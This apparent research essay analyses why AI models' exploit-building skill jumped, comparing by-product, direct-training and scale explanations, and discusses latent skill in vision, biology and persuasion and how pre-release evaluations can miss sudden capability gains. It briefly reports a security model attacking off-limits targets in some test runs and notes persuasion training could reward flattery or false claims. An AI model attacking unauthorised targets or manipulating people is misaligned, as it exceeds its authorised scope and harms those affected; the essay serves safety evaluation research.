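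Even when a developer trains a model for security, most of its exploit skill may come from other training. Coding made up 68% of the reinforcement learning tasks for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and security made up 4%. Suppose a unit of coding practice adds half as much exploit skill as a unit of security practice. In the weighted-sum model of transfer, coding then contributes 0.5 × 68 = 34 and security contributes 4. If a unit of coding practice adds only a twentieth as much, coding contributes 3.4, slightly less than security. Nobody has measured how much coding practice adds relative to security practice in a leading model.

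The causes can also multiply each other's effects. Suppose a developer adds the same 1,000 exploit tasks to the training of two models and lets each model try every task 16 times. A weak coder that succeeds in 0.1% of attempts will have both successes and failures on about 16 of the tasks, and can learn only from those. A stronger coder that succeeds in 5% of attempts will learn from about 560, or 35 times as many. Its exploit skill could rise sharply because its coding had improved, but might not have done so without the exploit tasks.

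### What each explanation predicts

In their pure forms, the explanations make different predictions:

| | By-product of coding and reasoning | Direct security training | Larger pretraining run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains across skills | Exploits improve along with coding | Exploits improve much more than coding | Almost everything improves |
| Other developers | They catch up when their coding does | They catch up when they add security tasks | They catch up when they can train a model as large |
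| Smaller models | Good coders are also good at exploits | Enough security training makes up for size | They lag whatever their training |
| Specialised security models | Little better than the general model | Clearly better than the general model | Little better than a general model of the same size |

### Gains across skills

The odds of success rose about 12-fold on ExploitGym from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, but only 2.4- to 3.7-fold on coding tests. At first sight, this favours the explanation that exploit skill was trained for directly.

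The contrast largely disappears if we treat every task as a chain of 20 steps that must all go right. ExploitGym scores of 1.7% and 17.5% then imply that reliability per step rose from 81.5% to 91.6%, which multiplies the odds of getting a step right by 2.5. The same calculation gives multipliers of 2.2 for Terminal-Bench 2.0, 2.5 for SWE-bench Pro and 3.4 for SWE-bench Verified. A similar improvement per step across all the benchmarks would therefore produce scores close to those observed, with no special security training. The choice of 20 steps is arbitrary and real steps aren't independent, so the calculation shows only that gains this uneven could be a by-product.

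The next big rise, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, was also broad. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described significant advances in coding and security in early tests of Astra. At the launch, OpenAI also listed leading results in computer use, browsing, software engineering, science and office work, and credited research in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Those causes are consistent with all three explanations.

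The gains were still uneven. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, Astra scored 72.6% and Sol 65.7%. That is a 1.4-fold rise in the odds of success, although Astra also took about half as long. On the real-world attack challenges that Irregular ran, the odds rose 3.5-fold. The gap narrows but remains if both are treated as 20-step tasks, with the odds of success at each step rising 1.3-fold on OSWorld and 2.0-fold on the attack challenges. Something other than a uniform improvement probably helped with attacks, and it could be either coding or security training.

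### Other developers

GPT-5.5's release in the same month as Mythos Preview is consistent with both explanations. The timing makes it less likely that the jump depended on a secret of Anthropic's, and it fits the idea that both companies' coding models had reached a similar level. But OpenAI had started direct security training in February and released its first specialised security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in April, and GPT-5.5 may have benefited from the same work.

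AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open models, which anyone can download, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the strongest open model AISI had tested. It performed about as well as Opus 4.6, from February, on short security tasks, but only about as well as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on simulated networks. This lag of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured for most of 2025.

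The longer lag on simulated networks fits Anthropic's explanation, which implies that long attacks depend heavily on autonomy. But AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked security skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI also warned that the lag doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The direct-training hypothesis came with a forecast that existing open models, which it holds are already large enough, could reach roughly Mythos Preview's level within a year (by about April 2027) with suitable training. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's large gain on ExploitBench is a step in that direction, although security practice was only one of its possible causes.

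### Smaller models

Xiaomi's smaller model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, nearly matched GPT-5.6 Sol on a coding test but was far behind it on ExploitBench. This counts against the simplest by-product explanation, that exploit skill comes with coding skill, but fits either of the others. A small model may know too little about how browsers manage memory, or OpenAI may have given Sol more security practice.

Google has tried the opposite combination, a small model with specialised training. Build Fast with AI's *Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber vs GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber scored 86.2% on CyberGym with one attempt per task. Mythos Preview had scored 83% in April. In an internal Google test, Flash Cyber produced 2.6 times as many correct patches as commercial models that were much larger.

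If these figures hold up, targeted work can make up for a large difference in model size when reproducing and patching flaws. The figures don't establish the same for exploits. The two CyberGym scores also come from different companies' tests, and both are near the top of the scale.

### Specialised models

OpenAI's specialised security models come closest to an experiment, because each is a version of a general model that OpenAI adapted for security work. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), published in June, compares GPT-5.5-Cyber with the general GPT-5.5:

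| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym (building exploits) | 25.95% | 39.5% | 1.9 times |
| SEC-bench Pro (finding flaws and proving them) | 63.1% | 69.8% | 1.4 times |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 81.8% | 85.6% | 1.3 times |

Specialising the model helped most with exploits, as the direct-training hypothesis predicts. However, OpenAI also made GPT-5.5-Cyber more willing to help with such tasks. Refusals count as failures, so some of the gain could come from fewer refusals rather than more skill.

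The difference in willingness can be very large. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95% of requests for help with tasks such as chaining exploits and getting around login systems. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, and 2% when OpenAI switched off the separate filters that screen requests.

The differences in skill between these two models were much less consistent. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym and on an internal test of finding unknown flaws and judging their severity. It did worse on another internal test, which OpenAI attributed to its shorter reports. On ExploitBench, Sol did better within the standard limit of 300 turns, so refusals can't have held it back much there. The gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.6-Cyber had improved on some tasks "that we directly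 trained for", but not enough for a "Critical" rating.

GPT-6 Astra, a general model, reached that rating in September. So moving from one general model to the next added more than GPT-5.6-Cyber's specialised training had, at least on the abilities OpenAI uses for its ratings. General progress could explain this, but OpenAI may also have used what it learned from its specialised models to train Astra.

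In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the targets a researcher has authorised. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports OpenAI's claim that the model beats Astra on most security tasks. The article also reports that Irregular, whose findings appear in the system card, found the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps.

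The by-product explanation predicts that near-tie, but at least two other explanations are possible. Astra may already have had most of the useful security training, in which case adding more would change little. The tests may also have been too easy to separate the models. Astra already had a perfect score on Irregular's short tasks in network attacks and exploitation, but not on the long attacks in CyScenarioBench. If Irregular used similar tests for GPT-6 Cyber, the specialised model improved on the ones that left room for improvement.

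Part of the new training also had an aim other than skill. OpenAI built a test that surrounds a difficult target with easy ones that are off limits. Riley reports that, without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked a forbidden target in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI's results make it likely that direct training can improve exploit skill, but they don't establish that Mythos Preview needed such training. A general model matching its specialised counterpart is weak evidence that the skill came as a by-product, unless we know what the general model was trained on.

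### What would settle the question

Anthropic could settle much of this question by publishing the share of post-training tasks in which the reward depended on finding, fixing or exploiting a security flaw. Xiaomi has published a similar figure, so Anthropic could do this without releasing the tasks. A share near zero would rule out direct training as the main cause.

Anthropic could also run the same exploit test on versions of Mythos Preview saved throughout its training. Scores that rose during ordinary coding practice would support Anthropic's explanation that the skill came as a by-product, while scores that stayed flat until security tasks were added would support the view that it was trained for.

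In the most informative experiment, a developer would take two pretrained models, one the size of Opus and one the size of Mythos Preview, and post-train each twice. One run would use the full set of tasks. The other would replace every security task with an ordinary coding task, so that the amount of practice stayed the same.

| Result on an exploit test | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Removing security tasks makes little difference at either size | By-product of general training |
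| Removing them ruins the score at both sizes | Direct training |
| Both large models do far better than both small ones | Larger pretraining run |
| Only the large model with security tasks does well | A combination of size and direct training |

The developer would already have the pretrained models, so it would pay only for the later training. At Xiaomi's prices, four runs would cost about $10 million, though a leading American developer would probably spend more.

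It would be hard to decide what counts as a security task, because repairing an ordinary memory bug in a browser may teach a model much of what it needs to exploit one. The developer could repeat the experiment with a stricter filter that removes every task involving memory errors or crashes. If exploit skill still appeared under the loose filter but not under the strict one, it could be true both that Anthropic never explicitly trained for exploits and that, as its critics say, the model had been practising for them all along.

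## Which little-trained skills could jump next

Exploit development is close to coding, which developers were already training models heavily to do. Many other skills get much less training, and some may be far weaker than they could be.

In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), Daniel Paleka argues that AI progress is much more obvious in coding than elsewhere because every leading developer is trying to automate AI research. They train other skills mainly to earn money or to attract investors and staff. Because developers constantly work to improve AI's research skills, they quickly use up the easy improvements. Slow progress there therefore means that the work is hard, while slow progress in teaching or fiction may only mean that nobody has tried.

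Paleka therefore expects AI research to advance fairly steadily, and other intellectual work to change more abruptly once developers turn to it. He also expects a year or two in which public models are "severely underelicited" outside AI research, meaning they could do much more with suitable training or prompting.

Constant effort doesn't guarantee steady progress, though. The small model that learned the Manufactoria puzzles seemed stuck for a long time before it suddenly improved, although its training never paused. Paleka doesn't know whether AI research will advance smoothly throughout. He claims only that it should advance more smoothly than other skills.

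Skills that earn money have also turned out to be a large exception. Developers already train models for office work rather than waiting for AI research to finish. The argument applies best to skills that neither help with AI research nor earn much money.

### Deliberate and accidental progress

Paleka divides the history of AI skills into three phases. Before large-scale pretraining, developers chose a skill and trained a model on data for it, or wrote a program to do the task. From 2019 to 2023, they trained models on broad internet text, and many skills improved together without anyone choosing them. Since then, progress has again been deliberate, coming from carefully chosen data and reinforcement learning environments.

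He thinks a fourth phase is likely, in which reinforcement learning starts to improve skills that developers don't train. But he expects less of this accidental progress than in 2019 to 2023, because the remaining skills are more specialised and less related to each other.

The experiments on transfer fit this forecast so far. Training on many kinds of task helps with new ones, but usually by only a few points. If Mythos Preview's exploit skill was a by-product of training on coding, that would be a sign of the fourth phase, in which neglected skills would improve without being trained directly and fewer of them would jump.

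### What a delay does

An example with invented numbers shows how delaying training in a skill produces a jump. Suppose the level a model could reach with thorough training rises by one unit a month for every skill. The model reaches 95% of that level in a skill the developer targets and 40% in one the developer neglects. In month 24 the developer starts training the neglected skill, and six months later it has caught up with the targeted one.

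| Month | Potential | Targeted skill | Neglected skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| 24 | 24 | 22.8 | 9.6 |
| 30 | 30 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| 36 | 36 | 34.2 | 34.2 |

The neglected skill gains 18.9 units in six months, or 3.15 a month. That is nearly eight times its earlier pace of 0.4 a month, even though potential grows no faster than before. About 13 of the 18.9 units were already available in month 24. After month 30, the skill grows by 0.95 a month, the same rate as the targeted skill.

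If a targeted skill realises a share $a$ of potential and a neglected one a share $b$, and the developer waits $T$ months and then trains for $d$ months, the pace rises by a factor of:

$$\frac{a}{b} + \frac{(a-b)\,T}{b\,d}$$

If the wait is 12 months instead of 24, the factor falls from 7.9 to 5.1. If the skill were already at 80% of its potential, the factor would be only 1.9. A large jump therefore requires developers to neglect a skill badly and for a long time, then train it quickly.

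### Low skill and low potential

The calculation assumes that the latent skill exists, that someone can build a checker for it, and that someone wants it enough to pay for the training.

Latent skill is the hardest of these to establish. Suppose one skill has a potential of 24 and realises 40% of it, while another has a potential of 12 and realises 80%. Both score 9.6, so a tester sees no difference between them. Training both to 95% of their present potential would raise the first to 22.8 but the second only to 11.4.

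Testers can look for latent skill by giving a model more attempts, better instructions, more time to reason or better tools. A large improvement shows that the ordinary score understated what the model could do. A model that doesn't improve could still learn the skill later, as the Manufactoria model did after extra attempts hadn't helped.

### Visual perception

Models that solve research problems in mathematics still miscount objects in pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. At least three of four people had solved each group's original question, and for every question, at least one earlier model had failed.

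Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%). On the candidate questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures, while models did the reverse.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, because the models solved a question at least once in nearly every group. This standard is generous, since it allows 16 attempts at four questions. A model that can't count reliably may also get the right number by luck, and more than half of the counting errors were near misses. On average, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, which looks more like a missing skill than an unreliable one.

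Extra reasoning brings out little hidden ability in vision. Cutting the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reduced its consistency (the chance of getting all 16 attempts in a group right) by 42 points on mathematics and procedures but by only 3 points on vision. If a model has misread a picture, reasoning for longer won't help much.

Models score lower on a harder test, *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which has 2,876 visual questions, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. The researchers kept only questions that three people answered correctly, then removed those that models already found easy. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of all the questions in at least one of three attempts, but only 27.5% of the counting questions. Because the researchers selected for difficulty, these figures don't mean that the model fails at most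 everyday counting.

Su and colleagues point out that a low score identifies a gap in ability but can't show whether more data would close it. That requires a training experiment, though comparing successive models is a rough substitute. GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months before GPT-6 Astra, solved 10.7% of the counting questions.

Anthropic's models improved even more abruptly. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and released Fable 5.2 ten weeks later. The table gives each model's consistency on *Humanity's First Exam*.

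| Kind of question | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and language | 81.5% | 83.3% | 1.1 times |
| Mathematics and procedures | 70.8% | 83.3% | 2.1 times |
| Vision | 30.5% | 62.4% | 3.8 times |
| Space and position | 33.4% | 74.3% | 5.8 times |

The two weak areas improved far more than the two strong ones. The gains look steeper partly because the scoring requires 16 correct answers in a row. Across all question types, the share of single attempts that failed fell from 14.3% to 6.6%, a large but less dramatic improvement. Still, the 95% intervals for the two vision scores don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between them.

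This looks like the catch-up that Paleka predicted, although the scores can't show what caused it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the improved areas, along with coding and reasoning. OpenAI's models don't show the same pattern. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the vision score rose from 73.9% to 90.2%, but the odds of success rose somewhat more in mathematics and procedures.

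A checker for basic perception is easy to build. A program can draw 37 eggs, record 37 as the correct count, and vary the number, overlap and lighting without limit. It is less certain that practice on drawings carries over to photographs. Demand for better perception is also strong, because models that operate computers have to read the screen and robots have to locate objects. Perception therefore meets the conditions for a jump better than biology or persuasion does, and in Anthropic's models the jump may already have happened.

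### Biology

Better perception would also help beginners in a laboratory, who often need to know what has gone wrong in a dish or on an instrument. AISI found in mid-2025 that models had begun to outperform experts at answering such questions from pictures of laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial to test whether AI models can get beginners through an experiment, which is different from giving good advice. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet and the leading models of the time, with the models' safety filters off, while the other had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques.

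Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), but the difference was just short of statistical significance. It also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

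So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them.

The result was weak partly because of the models' own limits, such as often giving wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one of the tasks. But the participants also didn't use everything the models could do. They had only four hours of training in how to use models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, and the models in the trial are now more than a year old.

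Results for written plans were much stronger. AISI asked non-experts to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for people with a model as for people with only the internet. AISI also reports that novices in its internal laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with the model, but in the trial, heavier use of models didn't predict success at growing cells. This disagreement is hard to resolve because AISI has published few details of its studies. The results suggest that models have plenty of latent skill in planning and advice, and that beginners struggle to turn it into finished laboratory work.

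Anthropic's policy has one threshold, CB-1, for models that can help with known chemical and biological weapons, and a higher one, CB-2, for models that can help with new kinds. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

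In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with the decision and quotes the evidence behind it. Anthropic gave people 16 hours to work on a research problem with the model. In the version about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submitted work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

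No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. The amount of work it saved had nearly doubled, but its plans remained impractical. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic hasn't said what score would have crossed the threshold.

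A developer that wanted to train this judgement would have trouble checking it. MCNAIR, in an outside review of Anthropic's September decision on Mythos 5.1, noted how much the company depended on tests that need a lot of human work. The newest automatic test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May and involved designing RNA sequences. Skills that a program can score, like sequence design, could improve quickly, but skills that need a real experiment for every attempt can't unless a model learns to predict the results well enough to replace the experiments. That approach worked for small machine learning experiments, but biological experiments are slower and often harder to repeat.

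Demand for AI help with biology is strong and mostly legitimate. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's blocks on biology by about 85% in August because they were stopping too much harmless work. Anthropic still barred work with a high risk of misuse, such as virology and toxicology. It also lets approved biomedical research organisations use Mythos, which has fewer restrictions than Fable.

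A model can get better at skills useful for making weapons even if nobody intends it. A developer that trains a model to design medicines also trains it to reason about how molecules affect the body, much as practice in repairing software may teach a model to attack it. A jump in biological design is therefore plausible, but a jump in what a beginner can complete alone in a laboratory is less likely, because the beginner's manual skill and experience don't improve with the model.

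### Persuasion

There is much less public evidence on persuasion. In a review of models released up to October 2025, AISI reported that models' persuasive abilities were increasing. That trend doesn't show how much more persuasive models could become if developers trained them for it.

There are reasons to suspect that models have a large reserve of untapped persuasive ability. Pretraining text contains many attempts to change people's minds, including advertisements, speeches, sermons and arguments. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then trains models to give answers that people like. But people can like an answer without changing their minds, and this evidence doesn't establish that a model could become far more persuasive than a skilled person.

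The obvious way to score persuasion is to survey people's opinions before and after they read a message, but this gives a very noisy reward. Suppose two messages differ by one point in their average effect on a 100-point scale, and individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points. A tester would need about 6,300 people per message for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Training doesn't need a reliable answer for every comparison, because random errors partly average out, but surveys on this scale would still be expensive.

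A company with millions of users can get feedback more cheaply by recording whether people buy something, sign a petition or keep a subscription after talking to its model. These results arrive quickly and a program can count them. Training on them may also reward flattery, pressure or false claims, since the count doesn't depend on why somebody agreed. Replacing people with a model that predicts their reactions would cost even less, but the model being trained to persuade could learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes, as the model trained on predicted research results did.

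Sellers and political campaigns would pay for persuasive AI. A leading developer might still refuse to train for persuasion directly, since the public would probably object, but the skill could also grow out of training with a harmless-sounding name, such as sales or customer retention. Persuasion therefore meets the demand condition, and it has a workable though flawed checker. The third condition, latent skill, is the least certain, and a low score from today's models wouldn't rule it out.

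### Will the pattern recur?

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, one commentator predicted with high confidence that in other fields, too, AI would slowly become moderately good until a new model was suddenly extremely good. The commentator's examples included medical breakthroughs, the replacement of whole professions, and the production of biological weapons.

The prediction doesn't specify a skill or date, so it is almost certain to come true in some form. If people care about 50 skills, and each has an independent 2% chance of jumping at any major release, the chance of at least one jump is 64% per release and 95% over three releases. Fable 5.2's gains in perception arguably count as a jump already. But the prediction gives no reason to expect a jump in biological weapons in particular, and success in one field is weak evidence about another that lacks a good checker.

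Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are more doubtful about work that programs can't check. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see "a growing chasm" between its performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests with better models and better software around them.

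The calculation with delayed training also predicts a growing gap. The targeted skill is 6.6 units ahead of the neglected one in month 12 and 13.2 ahead in month 24, just before the gap closes. So we can't tell from the gap alone whether open-ended skills haven't been trained yet or models lack the potential for them. The rejected papers leave the same ambiguity, because they measure only what the agents can do now.

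The two views differ over what would happen if a developer trained agents hard on open-ended work, for example by paying experts to grade thousands of research papers. If the agents' papers improved quickly, that would suggest they had been poor mostly for lack of training. If the papers were still poor, that would support the view that the difficulty has other causes too. The small model that learned to propose better machine-learning experiments than GPT-6 Sol is some evidence for the lack-of-training explanation, though only for one part of research.

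Kapoor and colleagues also argue that people and organisations will limit how fast society changes, even when AI's abilities grow quickly. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless governments and researchers find faster ways to test drugs. How much protection such delays give depends on the skill. A sudden improvement in drug design would reach patients slowly, whereas a chatbot that became much more persuasive could reach all its users on the day of the update.

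## How to detect a jump before it causes harm

If an update can give every user a dangerous skill on the same day, testers need to find it before the release. Developers already test models before release, but each cause of sudden success hides progress from a particular kind of test.

### What ordinary tests miss

A pass-or-fail score can stay at zero while a model learns half of a task. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never finished. Anyone who saw only the number of completed attacks couldn't have told it apart from a model that got stuck on the first step.

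A test shows little further progress once models score near its maximum. On MMLU, a broad examination where guessing would score 25%, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a model that answered correctly throughout couldn't score much above 93%. A model that made half as many real mistakes as GPT-4.1 would gain only about 1.5 points. Safety testers could once cite hard benchmarks that models failed as evidence of what AI couldn't yet do, but by early 2026 even METR's time-horizon tasks were becoming too easy for that, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026).

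Tests with small token budgets understate what a model can do with more time or more tries. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures time horizons, so that it can compare results across years. On its simulated networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that many models would still improve beyond that. Recent models gain the most from a higher limit, so the low limit understates their abilities the most and makes the trend look flatter than it is.

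A general index can hide rapid improvement in one skill. If a model goes from 0% to 50% on one of 40 equally weighted tests, its average rises by only 1.25 points. Mythos Preview did stand out on Anthropic's general index, but nobody could have told from the index that exploits were the skill to worry about.

Even a security test can cover the wrong kind of target. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the security company XBOW found Mythos Preview excellent at finding flaws but less effective at exploiting them. XBOW concentrates on web applications, whereas Anthropic saw the jump in browser engines and operating systems, so a tester with only XBOW's results might have missed it.

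### Scoring the steps

Partial credit makes progress visible before the first complete success. ExploitBench's 16 steps fall into five tiers, and Cheng and colleagues could see which tier each model got stuck on.

This kind of scoring requires somebody to know the path in advance and write a checker for every step, so it misses routes nobody expected. Of Mythos Preview's 226 successes on ExploitGym, 69 used a different flaw from the intended one, and a score based on steps towards the intended flaw might have given those attempts little credit.

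Step scores can also help to predict complete successes, but the obvious calculation goes wrong when steps are correlated. Suppose an attack has ten steps. Half the targets are easy, and a new model gets each step right 95% of the time on them. On the other half it gets each step right 65% of the time. A tester who sees only the average, 80%, will predict that $0.8^{10}$, or 10.7%, of attacks succeed. The true rate is:

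$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.95^{10} + 0.65^{10}) = 30.6\%$$

The table gives the same calculation for an older model that is 20 points worse at every step.

| Model | Steps right, easy targets | Steps right, hard targets | Predicted success | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 75% | 45% | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| Newer | 95% | 65% | 10.7% | 30.6% |

The prediction is too low because success at one step is a sign that the target is easy, which makes success at the next step more likely. A tester can avoid the error by multiplying the step rates for each target separately and averaging the results, but this requires enough attempts at each target to estimate its rates.

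Correlation is not the only source of error. AISI's results on The Last Ones allow a rough check with real models. If every step had the same chance $p$ of success and an attempt ended at the first failure, the average number of completed steps would be:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{32} p^k$$

Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies that $p$, the chance of completing each step, is about 95.3%, which gives a 22% chance of a complete attack. The early version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, which implies that $p$ is 97.6% and the chance of a complete attack is 46%.

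| Model | Average steps | Predicted complete attacks in 10 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 22 | 4.6 | 3 |

This time the predictions are too high, which would happen if a few hard steps stopped most attempts. With only ten attempts per model, chance could also explain the difference. Even so, a predicted success rate of 22% would have been a more useful warning in February than a score of zero.

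### More attempts and larger budgets

Ten failures in a row are weak evidence that a model can't do something. A model that succeeds 26% of the time will still fail ten times running in one case out of 20. In general, $n$ straight failures rule out a success rate of $p$ or higher with 95% confidence when:

$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05$$

Mythos Preview fully hijacked a program in about one of every 700 runs of Anthropic's crash test. A tester would need about 2,100 runs without a success to rule out a rate that low. A run of Opus 4.6 on AISI's simulated networks costs about $85, so 2,100 runs would cost nearly $180,000. A tester who wants to know whether a model can break into anything should spread the runs over many targets, because when one run on a target fails, other runs on it tend to fail too.

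Extra attempts need a reliable checker, and they reveal only what the model can already do occasionally.

Testers can learn more by measuring success at several budgets. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, the model's real limit is higher than the test shows, and the slope may be an early sign of change. Albert Ziegler of XBOW told Johnson that half a year earlier, a cheap open model would "just get lost" on a long task, so more time didn't help. By August 2026, cheap models could use the extra time well enough to overtake expensive ones. XBOW sells AI security testing, so it has a commercial interest here, but other testers could check the claim by plotting success rate against budget for old and new models.

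The budget also includes how copies of a model work together. Anthropic set teams of AI agents to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents that worked separately found 21 flaws, while agents that shared information found 266. The agents that shared information also used more tokens (27 million, compared with 6.5 million), which explains part of the difference. A test of a single agent would have missed the gain from cooperation.

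### Forecasts made before the test

If testers publish a forecast before they test a model, they can't decide afterwards that a surprising score was what they expected. A useful forecast includes a date, a range of scores, and what the developer will do if the score falls outside that range. The forecasts in the table were less formal, but they give some idea of how accurate such predictions are.

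| Forecast or assumption | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's trend for cyber time horizons, February 2026 | Doubling every 4.7 months | Two models far above the trend by May |
| Ajeya Cotra's forecast for software time horizons, January 2026 | About 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 | About a working week by November |
| Earlier trend for simulated theft from smart contracts | Doubling every 1.1 months | Doubling every 0.7 months |
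| Planning assumption for the biology trial with beginners | 40% complete the core tasks with AI | 5.2% |

AISI's trend implied that the time horizon would grow by about a third between February and April. AISI had warned that its curve was not a prediction, but people who plan defences need to assume some rate of growth.

The smart-contract trend comes from Cheng and colleagues, who had previously written that they expected it to flatten out eventually, but it sped up. A few large contracts strongly affect the totals, so the trend is a poor measure of general skill.

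The three forecasts about AI working alone were too low, while the assumption about AI helping beginners in a laboratory was far too high. Four cases can't establish a general error rate, and people may remember surprising failures better than accurate forecasts. But the cases suggest that a trend in what models achieve alone is a poor guide to what people achieve with them. Testers also can't predict a break in a trend from the trend itself, but they can use it to recognize quickly that a new score is unusual, provided that the test still has room for higher scores.

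A forecast is most useful when the developer has said which score would trigger action. Anthropic hadn't named such a score for its higher biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably didn't cross that threshold. But he expects someone will eventually overcome the weaknesses of these models, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

His doubt seems reasonable. Each round of the test needs teams of people and then expert graders, so Anthropic can't repeat it hundreds of times. Feasibility scores may also stay low until the model's last serious weakness disappears. The graders named several weaknesses, such as citing research that is only loosely relevant, and Anthropic could get more warning by scoring each one separately. If one faded between releases, the test would show it even if no plan was feasible yet.

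### Testing during training

Testing saved versions of a model during training gives a developer earlier notice of a jump than testing only the finished model. The two versions of Mythos Preview differed enough to change AISI's results, and AISI concluded that a notable jump doesn't always require a new model release.

In reinforcement learning, the checker already scores every attempt, so the developer has much of this information without extra testing. The Manufactoria model's long plateau below 1% looks flat on an ordinary graph, but a logarithmic scale would make any growth there easier to see, because a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% takes up as much space as a rise from 10% to 100%. A developer could also count how many tasks the model has solved at least once, and look for families of tasks that it begins to solve at the same time.

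Training records cover only the skills that the developer trains. To catch dangerous skills that emerge as by-products, someone must separately test saved versions of the model, often enough that a skill can't rise from negligible to dangerous between two tests. Outsiders can run these tests only if the developer gives them access. Neither the records nor these tests catch improvements that come after training, for example from better software built around the model.

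### Training a copy to reveal latent skill

A tester can also briefly train a copy of the model on a dangerous skill and see how quickly it improves. This can reveal that a model would learn the skill quickly even if it almost never succeeds now, which more attempts can't reveal.

In the small experiment with keys and locked chests, researchers could estimate in advance how likely a run was to improve suddenly. But when they gave runs several times as much training, most learned a skill that no run had learned before. A copy of a model that fails to learn a skill in a short test may therefore still learn it with more training.

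Two of OpenAI's full-size specialised security models can be compared with GPT-6 Astra, a later general model. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym in June 2026, well above the general GPT-5.5, and Astra scored 42.4% in September. If the settings were similar, the specialised model gave about three months' warning of Astra's score. The later GPT-5.6-Cyber gave less warning, because OpenAI judged it to be below the "Critical" rating that Astra received soon afterwards. Training a specialised copy shows what the current model can learn, but the next model may start from a much higher level.

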